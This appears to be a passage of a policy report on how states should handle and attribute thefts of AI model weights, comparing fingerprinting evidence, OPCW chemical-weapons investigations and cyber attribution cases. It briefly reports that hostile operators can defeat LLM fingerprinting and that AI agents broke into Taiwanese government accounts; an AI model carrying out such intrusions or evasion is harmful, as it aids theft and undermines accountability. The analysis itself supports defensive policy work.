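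Such clues are less reliable against a careful thief. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten recent black-box methods and found that a hostile operator could defeat most of them completely while keeping the model useful. Similar answers can also come from distillation, and Zhang and Goldstein note that unrelated models often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. A black-box match would therefore justify looking for the weights, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone of stealing them.

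### What investigators would have after a theft of weights

| Evidence | When investigators could get it | What it can show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access records | As soon as the developer notices the theft, if the records survive | Which accounts and servers the intruder used | The intruder can hide behind other people's accounts and servers |
| Answers to test questions | Once someone offers the suspected copy to users | That the model behaves like the stolen one | Distilled and unrelated models may behave alike, and the operator can interfere |
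| Comparison of weights | Once investigators have the suspected file | That the model descends from the stolen one | It does not identify the thief |

Investigators would normally have access records before they had a suspect model to test. Microsoft's researchers noticed the suspicious traffic from people allegedly linked to DeepSeek in 2024, before anyone could test R1. But distillation takes millions of requests over months, which gives investigators many chances to find a careless payment or a reused account. Someone stealing weights may need to copy the file only once, so the records might consist of a few logins and one large transfer to a rented server. A capable intelligence service could disguise these at least as well as the Chinese companies allegedly disguised their requests.

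Investigators may also struggle to use what they find. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues traces that AI systems leave behind, such as access logs, training checkpoints, rental contracts for chips, and marks that developers hide in their models. It finds that investigators often don't know which traces to look for, and that many have no established method of analysis. Access logs are among the better understood, because investigators have used them in ordinary hacking cases for decades.

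A comparison of weights could take years, or never happen. HonestAGI needed only four days because Huawei had put its model online. An intelligence service that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to publish it, so the victim might have to break into the service's computers to get a copy. Some international lawyers think a government should not base a public accusation on evidence obtained that way.

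Even a perfect match would not identify the thief. Suppose an intelligence service steals a model and sells it to a company, which passes a copy to a criminal gang. All three copies would match the original equally well. Zhang and Goldstein concede that their method can't yet show which copy came from which. HonestAGI's correlation doesn't show which of two models came first, because it is the same in both directions. This hardly mattered with Pangu, because Alibaba had already published Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. The developer of a secret model would need dated records to prove that its version was older.

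A leak in January 2024 shows how the two kinds of evidence can complement each other. An anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Nasery and colleagues note that it was a company's internal model, which had been shared privately with early users. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed an employee of one of its customers. The published file could show whose model it was, but identifying the source of the leak depended on knowing who had been given a copy.

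A fingerprint in a notice could be more useful for finding stolen weights than for proving guilt. The sender could include the 192 spreads that HonestAGI's method would produce for a 48-layer model, and cloud companies could compare them with suspicious files on their servers without receiving the stolen weights. Sharing the spreads would reveal the number of layers, which some developers keep secret, and the comparisons would produce some false alarms. But the recipients could start looking on the first day, whether or not anyone had a suspect.

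Developers could also prepare by hiding a different mark in each copy of a model that they store or share. If a stolen copy turned up, its mark would show which server or customer it came from, and investigators could focus on the access records there. They might find that the intruder used a particular employee's password, but to name a state, they would still have to find out who stole the password and for whom.

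## Chemical weapons inspectors: separating the facts from the blame

A developer can prove that a model descends from its own and still not know who stole the weights. Chemical weapons inspectors have a similar problem when they can identify a poison but not the people who released it. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention on behalf of 193 member states. In Syria, the inspectors were at first allowed only to establish whether anyone had used a chemical weapon. Four years later, the members voted to let the OPCW name perpetrators there, though Russia, China and 22 other countries voted against it.

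### From finding the poison to naming the attacker

The OPCW announced its Fact-Finding Mission on 29 April 2014, after repeated reports of poison gas in Syria's civil war. The OPCW says the mission's mandate "does not include identifying who is responsible for any alleged attacks". Its experts interviewed patients, doctors and witnesses, and divided samples among laboratories that worked independently of each other. In 21 reports on 74 alleged attacks, they found that someone had used chemical weapons, or probably had, in 20. The chemical was chlorine in 14 cases, sarin in three and mustard agent in three. Some of the other 54 allegations may also have been true, because evidence can disappear before inspectors arrive.

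Syria accepted the mission but probably would have refused one that could blame its army. The narrow mandate may therefore have helped inspectors get into the country.

In August 2015, the UN Security Council unanimously created a second body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, to find out who was responsible. The Mechanism attributed three attacks in 2014 and 2015 to the Syrian armed forces, and attacks on two other towns to the Islamic State group (ISIL). On 26 October 2017, it blamed the Syrian government for releasing sarin at Khan Shaykhun 205 days earlier.

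Two days before that report, Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted in favour, according to UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel*. Sanders-Zakre reported in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* that Russia left open the possibility of changing its position once it had seen the findings. After the findings blamed Syria, Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate, on 16 and 17 November, and the mechanism had to stop work.

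Russia said the process needed substantial reform. Its one reasonable complaint was that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun. The alternative it backed got only four votes. The Fact-Finding Mission, which did not assign blame, continued its work. A body that names states can lose its mandate if it names an ally of a government that must agree to renew it.

Britain and 30 other countries then took the matter to the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to let the organisation itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), also lets the organisation help identify perpetrators elsewhere, but only if the country where the attack happened is investigating and asks for help.

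According to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a review of that year's events, Russia replied that only the Security Council could attribute an attack to a state. Iran said the Convention gave the OPCW's staff no such role, and Syria called the decision "politicized". The argument suited Russia, which could veto any attribution in the Council. But India, South Africa and the Philippines also opposed the decision, and the 82 votes in favour came from fewer than half of the OPCW's members.

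The dispute then moved to the budget. In October 2018 a spending plan that included the new work got 27 votes on the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, one short of the two-thirds it needed. The full membership passed the budget the next month by 99 votes to 27. If the drafters of a treaty on stolen weights wanted an international body to name thieves, they would probably do better to include that power from the start than to add it later.

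### How the OPCW's investigators reach a name

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It takes only cases where the Fact-Finding Mission has already found that someone used, or probably used, a chemical weapon and where the joint mechanism reached no conclusion. The team can name people, military units, groups and governments. It does not decide whether anyone is guilty of a crime or whether a state has broken the Convention, which is up to the member states. It passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors.

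The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which the OPCW (2026) explains as having a sufficient and reliable body of information. This standard is common in international fact-finding and lower than the one courts require for a criminal conviction. The team applies it to every finding, so governments can't tell from the phrase alone whether the team was nearly certain or only just persuaded. They would learn more if the team stated its confidence level, as intelligence agencies do.

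The team's fifth report, from January 2026, shows what it takes to meet the standard. On 1 October 2016 a cylinder of chlorine burst near a cave system in the town of Kafr Zeita and injured at least 35 people. The investigators considered four explanations:

- Someone had released a chemical there and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack.
- Nobody had used a chemical weapon, and the patients in the videos were acting.
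- An aircraft had dropped the weapon.
- Someone had delivered it in another way.

They also considered whether a rogue unit could have acted without orders. The OPCW had stored the cylinder since April 2017, so laboratories could examine its corrosion and paint for signs of chlorine. Outside experts simulated more than 40,000 paths it might have taken to the ground. The team also reviewed over 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. It concluded that a Syrian Air Force helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite unit, had taken off from Hama airbase and dropped the cylinder between 19:00 and 19:40. The public version of the report blacks out the unit commander's name.

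The earlier reports were similarly specific. Al-Bab (2020) quoted the first, which traced a sarin bomb to one brigade of the Syrian Air Force and the base its aircraft had taken off from. The second concerned chlorine that affected at least 12 people in Saraqib, according to Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021).

| Attack | Date of the team's report | Time since the attack | Whom the team named |
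| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ltamenah, March 2017 (three attacks) | 8 April 2020 | 3 years | Syrian Air Force |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | 12 April 2021 | 3 years 2 months | Syrian Air Force |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | 27 January 2023 | 4 years 9 months | Syrian Air Force |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | 22 February 2024 | 8 years 5 months | ISIL |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | 21 January 2026 | 9 years 3 months | Syrian Air Force |

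Syria is the only state on the list, but the team's mandate covers only attacks in Syria, so this says little about bias.

Most of the delay came before the investigation began. The team did not exist until 2019, and it could not take up Kafr Zeita until the Fact-Finding Mission had reported on it, in January 2022. It started on the case in March 2024 and finished in December 2025. The joint mechanism took 205 days over Khan Shaykhun, which is a better guide to how fast such a body can work when it already exists and the attack is recent. Even that is close to the 196 days the EU and the UK took over Poland.

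The accused government also slowed the team's work. The team can't compel anyone to hand over evidence, and until Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024, his government refused to let it into the country. The government rejected the Saraqib findings as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

The attack on Douma shows how hard it is to keep facts apart from blame. In an assessment leaked in 2019, OPCW engineer Ian Henderson judged it more likely that the two chlorine cylinders had been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. How the cylinders got there was a question of fact, but because the rebels had no helicopters, the answer also pointed to one side or the other. The identification team later concluded that at least one Tiger Forces helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people, according to Asharq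 Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. Technical details in a notice of stolen weights could point to a state in the same way.

The findings had mild consequences. According to HSToday, the Executive Council condemned Syria after the first report. In April 2021, nine days after the second, the members suspended Syria's right to vote in the OPCW. They restored it in July 2026 because the country's circumstances had changed so much, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

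Syria's new government has been far more helpful. In September 2025 it gave the identification team documents about Kafr Zeita, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations. The OPCW (2026) reported that the Fact-Finding Mission resumed work inside the country in November 2025. In October 2026 the Syrian state news agency said the government had handed over about 100,000 documents on Assad's chemical weapons programme (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). The next month, the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, praised the government's cooperation in destroying the weapons, according to Ibrahim (2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

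Syria's new rulers fought Assad and gain from proof of his crimes, so investigators can't treat them as neutral. Still, a government's own records are the kind of evidence that was missing from the published case against Park Jin Hyok. The OPCW got such records only because the accused government fell, and investigators of a weight theft should not expect that to happen.

### Salisbury: inspectors confirm the poison and Britain names Russia

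The OPCW divided the work differently in 2018. On 4 March, someone in Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. Eight days later, Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent Soviet scientists developed, and asked the OPCW to check that finding.

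The OPCW's inspectors collected their own samples, and on 12 April, 39 days after the attack, the organisation confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. It did not say who had made or used the chemical, which it named only in a confidential report for member states and not in its public summary. In the June decision, the members condemned the attack and noted that Britain had identified a Novichok, again without mentioning Russia.

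The inspectors' finding made one part of Britain's case hard to dispute, but it couldn't prove the rest. The head of Porton Down, the British military laboratory that analysed the poison, said publicly that his scientists had not established where it came from. Ministers relied on secret intelligence to identify its source.

More than 20 countries, many of them British allies, had expelled Russian diplomats by the end of March, about two weeks before the OPCW inspectors reported. Independent confirmation may therefore matter less to close allies than to governments that have no particular reason to trust the accuser.

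The OPCW had no power to name anyone when it published its findings on 12 April, but leaving out the name did not keep it out of trouble either. The next day, Dutch intelligence officers caught a team from Russia's GRU near its headquarters in The Hague. The Dutch defence minister told parliament that the team had equipment for intercepting Wi-Fi and was preparing to hack the OPCW's networks. McLeish notes that the OPCW found no sign that it had lost any information.

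### Proposals for an international cyber investigator

Several groups have proposed a similar body for cyberattacks. A 2014 paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggested a council of states to both attribute attacks and settle the resulting disputes. Microsoft later proposed an organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also receives accident notices under the 1986 nuclear convention.

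RAND's plan, which Microsoft paid for, was the most detailed. In *Stateless Attribution*, Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research institutes. Unlike the other two plans, it kept governments out, as the Internet Governance Project (2017) pointed out. Davis and colleagues argued that governments often can't publish their evidence, make accusations for political reasons, and would steer investigators away from cases that might expose their own hacking.

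Only a victim could ask the consortium to investigate, and the consortium could refuse. A small team, often of fewer than ten people, would examine the records under a confidentiality agreement. Members would analyse the evidence separately before looking for a consensus, and would publish majority and minority opinions if they couldn't reach one. The accused could respond before publication. The consortium would then publish every finding with a confidence level, but would not recommend penalties.

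Allied accusations may all rest on one source, a weakness the separate analyses would avoid. A published minority opinion would also have helped when ESET and CERT Polska disagreed over Poland.

The consortium would cope less well with a theft of weights by a capable intelligence service. Davis and colleagues accept that some cases can't be solved without government intelligence, and they want the consortium to say so publicly when that happens. Thefts by the best hackers are the most likely to fall into this group. Davis and colleagues also suggested drawing members from Microsoft and Huawei, among others. Both companies now develop AI models, so some of the experts investigating a theft might work for the victim's competitors, or even for a suspect.

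A cyber investigator would not settle the legal question either. States can escape responsibility for both technical and legal reasons, so *Cyber attribution* (Tsagourias and Farrell, 2020) reviews proposals to change the legal rules as well as proposals for an international attribution agency. For example, proof that Park worked for Chosun Expo would not by itself have made the company's acts legally attributable to North Korea.

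### Why nobody has created one

No international body of this kind appears to exist yet. In May 2026, participants in Geneva Cyber Week were still discussing how to get from a technical finding to accountability, according to the Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026).

The main obstacle is secret evidence. Governments that hesitate to share their sources with close allies would be even less willing to share them with an organisation whose staff come from rival countries. The OPCW identification team that investigated Kafr Zeita included people from all five of the organisation's regional groups. That mix helps the team's credibility but would make an intelligence agency wary of sharing evidence with it.

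Governments also disagree about whether they want an investigator at all, and any state that spies online might one day be accused by one. The OPCW gets its authority from a treaty that bans chemical weapons outright. The American government and others have explicitly opposed a comparable treaty for cyber weapons. Davis and colleagues thought negotiations over an attribution body could last many years and still fail. Russia told the OPCW that only the Security Council may attribute attacks to states, and it would presumably make the same objection here.

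RAND's plan doesn't need a treaty, but without one, no state would have to cooperate with the consortium, pay for it or act on its findings. The OPCW's members can at least take away a state's vote.

Participants in a workshop at Chatham House, a British think tank, considered whether a cyber accountability mechanism was legally and politically feasible. Kenny (2020) wrote in *International Accountability Mechanisms* that existing institutions do not fit cyber operations, in which states rely heavily on private actors and hackers leave decoys. Private parties often hold the evidence too, and AI models are an extreme case.

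### When the evidence is on a company's servers

Salisbury is a better comparison than Syria for stolen weights, because investigators should get access more easily. In Syria, Assad's government was the suspect, and it controlled the country that inspectors needed to enter. After a theft of weights, the first evidence is on the victim's own servers, and a victim that asks for help will probably let investigators in.

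But Britain was a state asking for help on its own territory. An AI developer has other interests to protect, because its access records may reveal how it stores its models, who its customers are and which security rules its staff ignored. It might reasonably refuse to show them to an engineer from a country it suspects. The developer's own government could order it to hand over the records, but an international body would need the developer's consent, just as the OPCW's team depends on cooperation.

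Some of the OPCW's methods would still transfer well. Inspectors could give identical copies of the records to several laboratories, as the OPCW does with its samples, without using up the originals. On the day it discovers the theft, the developer could also calculate a hash of the records, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them. It could deposit the hash with the inspectors without showing them anything else, and they could later use it to check that the records hadn't changed.

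That would protect the records only after the deposit. Before then, an intruder who controlled the servers or an employee who wanted to hide a mistake could have changed them. Such records are easier to fake than the corrosion inside a chlorine cylinder, so investigators would want to compare them with data from another company, such as the network operator that carried the file.

Much of the evidence about the thief would also be outside the developer's systems. The stolen file may have passed through rented servers in three countries, owned by companies with no duty to cooperate with international inspectors. Inspectors could need evidence from all of those companies to blame a state, but they might not need it to confirm the theft. If the developer's records survived, inspectors could use those alone to establish whether someone had copied the complete weights, and perhaps how.

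Such a body would also be a target for theft. If it investigated several developers, it would hold a detailed account of how to break into each of them, and the GRU's attempt to hack the chemical weapons inspectors in The Hague suggests that someone would try to steal it. The body should avoid keeping the weights themselves, and could work with fingerprints or examine the files at the developer's premises.

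Other governments would benefit from an independent check even if it named nobody. They might suspect a developer of inventing a theft to explain a rival's progress, or a government of inventing one to justify sanctions. But the OPCW needed 39 days to confirm a poison in a country that wanted its help, and the first warning about stolen weights would have to go out sooner than that.

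## Require, permit or exclude: the cases compared

No government in these cases had a legal duty to name anyone. Each chose whether to accuse a state, when, and how precisely. The table is ordered from the quickest accusation to the slowest, with Singapore at the end because it named no country.

| Case | Whom the accuser named | Time to the name | Public evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
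| Huawei's Pangu model, 2025 | A company | 4 days after the model's release | Full method and scores | Denial, and the model's origin is still unclear |
| Salisbury poisoning, 2018 | Russia | 8 days | The type of poison, which the OPCW confirmed on day 39 | More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats |
| Poland's energy sector, 2025 | Russia, then the FSB's Centre 16 | 15 days, then 196 | None at first, then CERT Polska's report on day 32 | Denial, and EU and UK sanctions |
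| Sony Pictures, 2014 | North Korea, then Park Jin Hyok | 25 days, then nearly 4 years | A short statement, then 172 pages | Doubts at first, then charges without a trial |
| Albania, 2022 | Iran | 54 days | None from the government, but Microsoft's analysis a day later | Albania broke off relations, and hackers struck again within two days |
| Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | China's security ministry (three governments) or something vaguer (the rest) | 139 days | Hacking methods, but little on the ministry's role | Denial, and one arrest four years later |
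| Distillation, 2026 | Six companies, with the Chinese government "likely" aware | Nearly 2 years after the copying began | Specific claims, but few records | Denial, and AI talks continued |
| Winter Olympics, 2018 | The GRU and six of its officers | 983 days | Criminal charges | No trial |
| Syria, attacks of 2015–18 | The air force, and ISIL once | 3 to 9 years | Long public reports | Syria lost its OPCW vote for five years |
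| Singapore, 2025 | A threat group, but no country | While the attack was under way | A general description of methods | A complaint from the Chinese embassy, and no known retaliation |

Governments that took longer to make an accusation were usually more specific about whom they accused. Those that did so within two months named a country, those that took about five or six months named an agency or part of one, and the United States, after 983 days, named individual officers. Investigation explains only part of the delay, because governments also spent the time recruiting allies, preparing charges and combining cases. Euronews (2026) reported, for instance, that the EU's statement of July 2026 covered a campaign against at least nine countries.

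The accused governments rejected the charges regardless of how strong the evidence was or whether the accuser hedged, so other states can learn very little from a denial. The consequences depended a good deal on what the accuser did besides naming a state. Albania closed an embassy, while the EU, as Koroleva noted, blamed Centre 16 but did not add it to the sanctions list it announced that day.

We can't tell from these cases how often governments name the wrong state, because the real culprit rarely confesses. The cases also leave out governments that suspected someone but didn't say whom. Taiwan may be one of them. Its digital ministry named no source in August 2026 when it confirmed that AI agents had broken into government systems (Lee, 2026, *Dark models*).

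### Requiring a name

The best argument for requiring notices to name the suspected state is that a requirement would stop governments from hiding what they know. Anonymous American officials were blaming the GRU within 15 days of the Olympics attack, so an effective requirement could have put the name in an official notice more than two years sooner.

Requiring notices to name the suspected state could also give small states an excuse for naming a powerful one. A Singaporean minister could tell Beijing that a treaty had left the government no choice. The excuse would be rather weak, because Beijing would know that each government decides for itself whom it suspects.

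That freedom would also make the duty hard to enforce. A government could say that it suspects nobody or, worse, send no notice, in which case other countries may never learn of the theft. Eichensehr observes that the pressure to follow an accusation with charges or sanctions may put governments off making one. If every warning had to include an accusation, the same pressure could put them off sending warnings.

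Two proposals for policing AI agreements suggest ways to catch a government that stays silent about a theft. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers and give them secure channels that they could use anonymously, so a developer's employee could report a theft that the government had concealed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests treating a failure to report as a sign of complicity, since a host government should usually detect a violation on its territory before an international inspector does. Both ideas would work better for revealing a concealed theft than for revealing whom the government suspects. For example, an employee may know that the weights were stolen without knowing which state the intelligence service blames.

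Warnings would also be slower and less accurate. Intelligence agencies and diplomats would want to check the name before the warning went out, even if the engineers had finished their part. If a short deadline prevented those checks, the sender could be misled by planted clues like the ones that pointed to North Korea in the Olympics hack.

A doubtful name can also remain in use. CERT Polska linked the Polish attack to a different group in January 2026, but ESET's later review of hacking up to March still attributed the wiper to Sandworm with medium confidence, according to the June 2026 article *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*.

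AI may make early attribution even harder. Lee cites the Taiwanese company TeamT5, which saw Chinese state-linked groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development. If several groups use the same models to write their code, analysts may find fewer of the habits that once distinguished them.

### Leaving the choice to the sender

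Permitting names is the only one of the three rules with a direct record, because governments already choose whether to name a state. There is a good case for it, since the government sending the notice knows things that treaty drafters can't, such as whether a name would expose a spy, how much retaliation the country can bear, and whether other governments need the name to protect themselves. The sender can also issue the technical warning immediately and decide later whether to accuse a state.

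In past cases, governments with this freedom have often waited months and chosen wording that suited their politics as well as their evidence. A notice system would make this pattern easier to see. If a government named its rivals whenever it suspected them but never named its friends, recipients would, after a few notices, read a missing name as a hint that a friend was responsible. They could be wrong, since the sender might have no suspect.

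An optional accusation may also cause more offence than a compulsory one, because the accused state knows the sender could have left it out. Small countries have the most reason to worry about causing offence, so they might rarely use the option. Powerful countries would then make most of the accusations, as they do now.

Under a permissive rule, some notices would name the suspected state and others would not, for reasons that recipients couldn't check. But this inconsistency matters less than whether recipients are warned at all, and a permissive rule would be less likely than a compulsory one to suppress the warning.

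### Keeping names out

A notice that doesn't name a state can go out as soon as the developer and its government are confident that someone has copied the weights, even if they haven't settled who did it. Rivals can also join the system without agreeing to receive accusations through it. The OPCW's experience in Syria supports this. Its fact-finders, who weren't authorized to assign blame, continued working after Russia had ended the mandate of the investigators who were.

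The distillation case is consistent with the argument for exclusion, even though the accusation did not stop Washington and Beijing from agreeing on an AI incident channel later that month. The agencies made the accusation in a separate advisory, so the two governments could quarrel over it and still negotiate about the channel, which is roughly what an exclusion rule is meant to allow.

Security specialists disagree about how much naming the attacker helps the recipients of a notice. Eichensehr quotes the chief executive of Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, who saw "no value to our customers" in identifying their attackers. Dragos has a policy of not publicly blaming governments. Eichensehr thinks a name can help defenders work out what the intruders want, because a state is more likely than an ordinary criminal to look for secrets of strategic value. Egloff reports that,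 in the NSA's experience, defenders act faster when a warning identifies the adversary.

Saying only "a state intelligence service" might provide much of this benefit. But a government searching rented chips for the stolen model would need the country's name to know whose front companies to look for.

Excluding the state's name can't prevent a wrong guess, either. Journalists linked Singapore's attackers to China almost immediately, although ministers had not. If journalists guessed wrongly after a theft of weights, the sender of the notice would need permission to correct them. Under a strict ban on names, the sender couldn't even write that it did not suspect State X.

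### When the suspected thief receives the notice

A notice to every country would also reach the thief's government, which could learn from it that the developer had discovered the theft, when the theft happened and which servers investigators had found. That government could then wipe the servers, move the stolen copy and warn its hackers before investigators reached them. Egloff sees forcing hackers to replace their tools as a benefit of accusing them, but if investigators are still following the hackers, the victim can lose its best lead.

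A notice can reveal what investigators know even if it leaves out the name. The thief would learn almost as much from a list of server addresses as from a name, since it knows which addresses it used. A wrong name would also help the thief by showing that its false clues had worked. Even a truthful "unknown" could reveal that the investigators had made no progress.

Leaving the suspected state off the mailing list would amount to naming it. If 190 governments received a warning and one did not, somebody would tell the excluded government within days. A better method is to set the lists before any theft. All members would get a short notice with no sensitive detail. A smaller, standing group would get the server addresses and malware samples, and a country's absence from that group would reveal nothing about the particular theft.

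With a standing list, the developers who most need the technical details may be in countries outside the smaller group. The sender could give them a tool that detects the malware without explaining how investigators found it, although a skilled recipient could still learn something about the investigators' methods from the tool.

Sending the suspected state a notice also has advantages. Its leaders may not know what a contractor has done, and if its scientists are about to run a dangerous model without safeguards, they need a warning more than anyone. The notice could ask every recipient to check its data centres and reply within 14 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists requests for clarification and focused investigations as early steps, before pausing AI computing clusters or imposing partial penalties. An innocent government might find the stolen copy. A guilty one would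 probably reply that it had found nothing, but that would commit it to an account that investigators could test.

A standard request would also be an easy way to test offers of cooperation. On 14 July 2026, a day after the EU blamed Centre 16, Russia's mission to the EU said that Russia was ready to investigate cyber incidents with the EU but that the EU preferred public accusations, RIA Novosti reported. If a notice asked for specific server records and the state refused, such an offer would be harder to believe.

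Private contact doesn't always change the suspected state's behaviour. Eichensehr recounts that the Obama administration reportedly warned Russia privately in August and September 2016 about the hacking of the Democratic Party, and later accused it in public.

### What a name changes in law

Under Article 43 of the articles on state responsibility, a wronged state that wants to hold another responsible must notify that state of its claim. A government that only tells third countries it suspects another of stealing weights has therefore not made a legal claim. In its notice to the responsible state, the wronged state may also specify how to stop the wrong and make up for it, which after a theft might mean deleting every copy of the weights and disclosing who else received one.

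The claim has no required form and need not be in writing. A weight breach notice could therefore count as a claim if it went to State X, accused X of breaking international law and demanded that X delete the copies. A sender that only wants to warn people should say so, or a foreign ministry could treat a technical warning as the start of a legal dispute.

A state would not normally lose its claim by keeping quiet for a while. It can lose the claim by giving it up or by conduct that amounts to accepting its loss, which can include unreasonable delay. But in 1992 the ICJ let Nauru pursue a claim against Australia over mined land, although Nauru did not object in writing until more than 14 years after it learned Australia's position. Nauru's president had raised the matter twice in the meantime. A government that spends 200 days investigating a theft should therefore run little risk of losing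 its claim.

Countermeasures require more. Under Article 52, the wronged state must first call on the responsible state to meet its obligations, announce its decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. It can skip the announcement and the offer for urgent steps that protect its rights, such as temporarily freezing assets that the other state might withdraw. The measures must be proportionate and must aim to make the other state comply, not to punish it. They are lawful only if the theft broke international law, which is doubtful for quiet spying.

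A government that acts against a wrongly named state does so at its own risk. If it suspends an air treaty with State X over a theft X had nothing to do with, it has broken the treaty and owes X reparation, even if it honestly believed its investigators. Eichensehr quotes the British government's position that the victim must be "confident in its attribution" before responding. The American position is that states must act reasonably in the circumstances, and neither government sets a numerical threshold for confidence.

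Recipients are in a weaker legal position than the victim, because the law is unsettled on whether a state that has not been wronged may take countermeasures. A recipient that broke a treaty with X because of someone else's notice would risk both that the notice named the wrong state and that it had no right to take countermeasures even if the notice was correct. It could still safely take unfriendly but lawful steps.

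Secrecy creates a different risk for the victim. Eichensehr points out that if a state identifies the culprit only in private and then takes countermeasures, other countries may see its response as the first unlawful act. A government that plans to retaliate will therefore usually want to accuse the other state publicly at some stage, though it doesn't need to if it only wants others to change their passwords.

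If its government names a state, a developer whose insurance excludes attacks by states could also lose a large payment. Insurers cited war exclusions when they refused to pay companies that had lost hundreds of millions of dollars to the NotPetya malware, which the United States and its allies had blamed on the Russian military. One of those companies, the drug maker Merck, later won in the New Jersey courts. A developer with such an exclusion would have a reason to play down evidence of a state's involvement, or to delay telling the government about the theft.

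### One invented theft under all three rules

Suppose someone copies the complete weights of a leading model from a developer in Veldia, an imaginary country. Investigators suspect State X, but a criminal gang might have used the same servers. The figures that follow are illustrative.

Let p be the probability that X did it, G the gain from naming X correctly, and L the loss from naming it wrongly. Naming X is worth, on average,

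pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if

p > L / (G + L)

Suppose that for a notice to every country, G is 10 points and L is 40. L is then four times G, so the threshold is 4/5, and Veldia should name X only if p exceeds 0.8. Veldia could also name X in confidence to five allies. Fewer governments could then use the information, but a mistake would do much less harm, so let G and L both be 5.

| Time after discovery | Evidence against X | Illustrative p | Average value of naming X to everyone | Average value of naming X to five allies |
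| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours | The intruders used a server in X and familiar tools | 0.6 | −10 | +1 |
| 30 days | The payment for the server leads to a contractor that has worked for X | 0.8 | 0 | +3 |
| 200 days | An ally's independent intelligence also points to X | 0.95 | +7.5 | +4.5 |

The sample "require" clause would make Veldia name X on the first day, when it has a 40 percent chance of accusing an innocent country. Under the "permit" clause, Veldia could wait until its confidence had risen above 80 percent. Under the "exclude" clause, its notices would never mention X, but it could still accuse X at a press conference on day 200 and get the same 7.5 points. Exclusion therefore has little downside in this example, as long as Veldia is willing to accuse X elsewhere.

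The table leaves out a drawback of waiting. Other governments may need the name early to find the copy before X moves it. If the gain from naming X to everyone had shrunk to 2 points by day 200 and the loss was still 40, the threshold would be just over 0.95, and naming X would not be worthwhile at any of the three dates. This is the best argument against the view that more time always makes an accusation better.

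Under the "permit" rule, the outcome also depends on whose gains and losses Veldia counts. Much of the loss from a wrong accusation falls on X. If Veldia ignored X's share and treated the loss as equal to the gain, its threshold would drop to 0.5, and it would name X on the first day without any duty to do so. But if Veldia expected even a correct accusation to bring a 10-point loss from retaliation, it would stay silent on day 200 despite being 95 percent sure.

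Telling the five allies looks sensible from the start, but only if they are unlikely to leak the suspected state's name. If a leaked name does the same good and harm as one in a notice to everyone, telling the allies on the first day is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below one in eleven, or about 9 percent. By day 30 a leak would bring Veldia no loss on average, so the risk matters much less.

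No government could measure these quantities precisely, and different figures would change the answers. The calculation still helps show why people disagree. Two officials who both put p at 0.8 may disagree because one expects a false accusation to do twice as much harm as the other expects.

### Ways to combine the rules

**A field that accepts "unknown".** The sender would have to fill in a field about the perpetrator but could write "unknown". This avoids forced guesses and would add almost no burden for an honest sender, but a dishonest one could write "unknown" despite having a suspect. Drafters might add a separate answer, "withheld", for governments that have a suspect and won't share the name. That would be more truthful, but it would also reveal to the thief that the government had a suspect. "Not stated" would cover both unknown and withheld names while revealing less.

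The field could also record what kind of perpetrator the sender suspects, such as an insider, a criminal group or a state. It should allow for thefts that AI agents carry out. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which is about AI-initiated cyber operations, separates whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and a finding on one does not establish another.

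The intrusion in Taiwan shows why that separation is useful. According to Lee, up to eight AI agents worked for four days, got into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli company that described the attack could not tell which model the agents used. Even if it had identified a Chinese open-weight model, that would have been poor evidence against China, because anyone can download one.

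**A confidential annex.** Every member would receive a main notice that doesn't name the suspected state, and a smaller group would also receive an annex with the name and the reasons for suspicion. Scher and colleagues propose an international body, part of which would be required to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. The annex could go through a similar office or straight to other governments. Direct delivery is probably safer for secret intelligence, because fewer people would handle it and the sender could choose a group whose security it trusts.

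The annex would be most useful in the first month, when a name might help allies but would be too uncertain for a public accusation. It should stay optional, because if it were compulsory, senders with sensitive sources would have the same reasons as before to declare that they suspected nobody.

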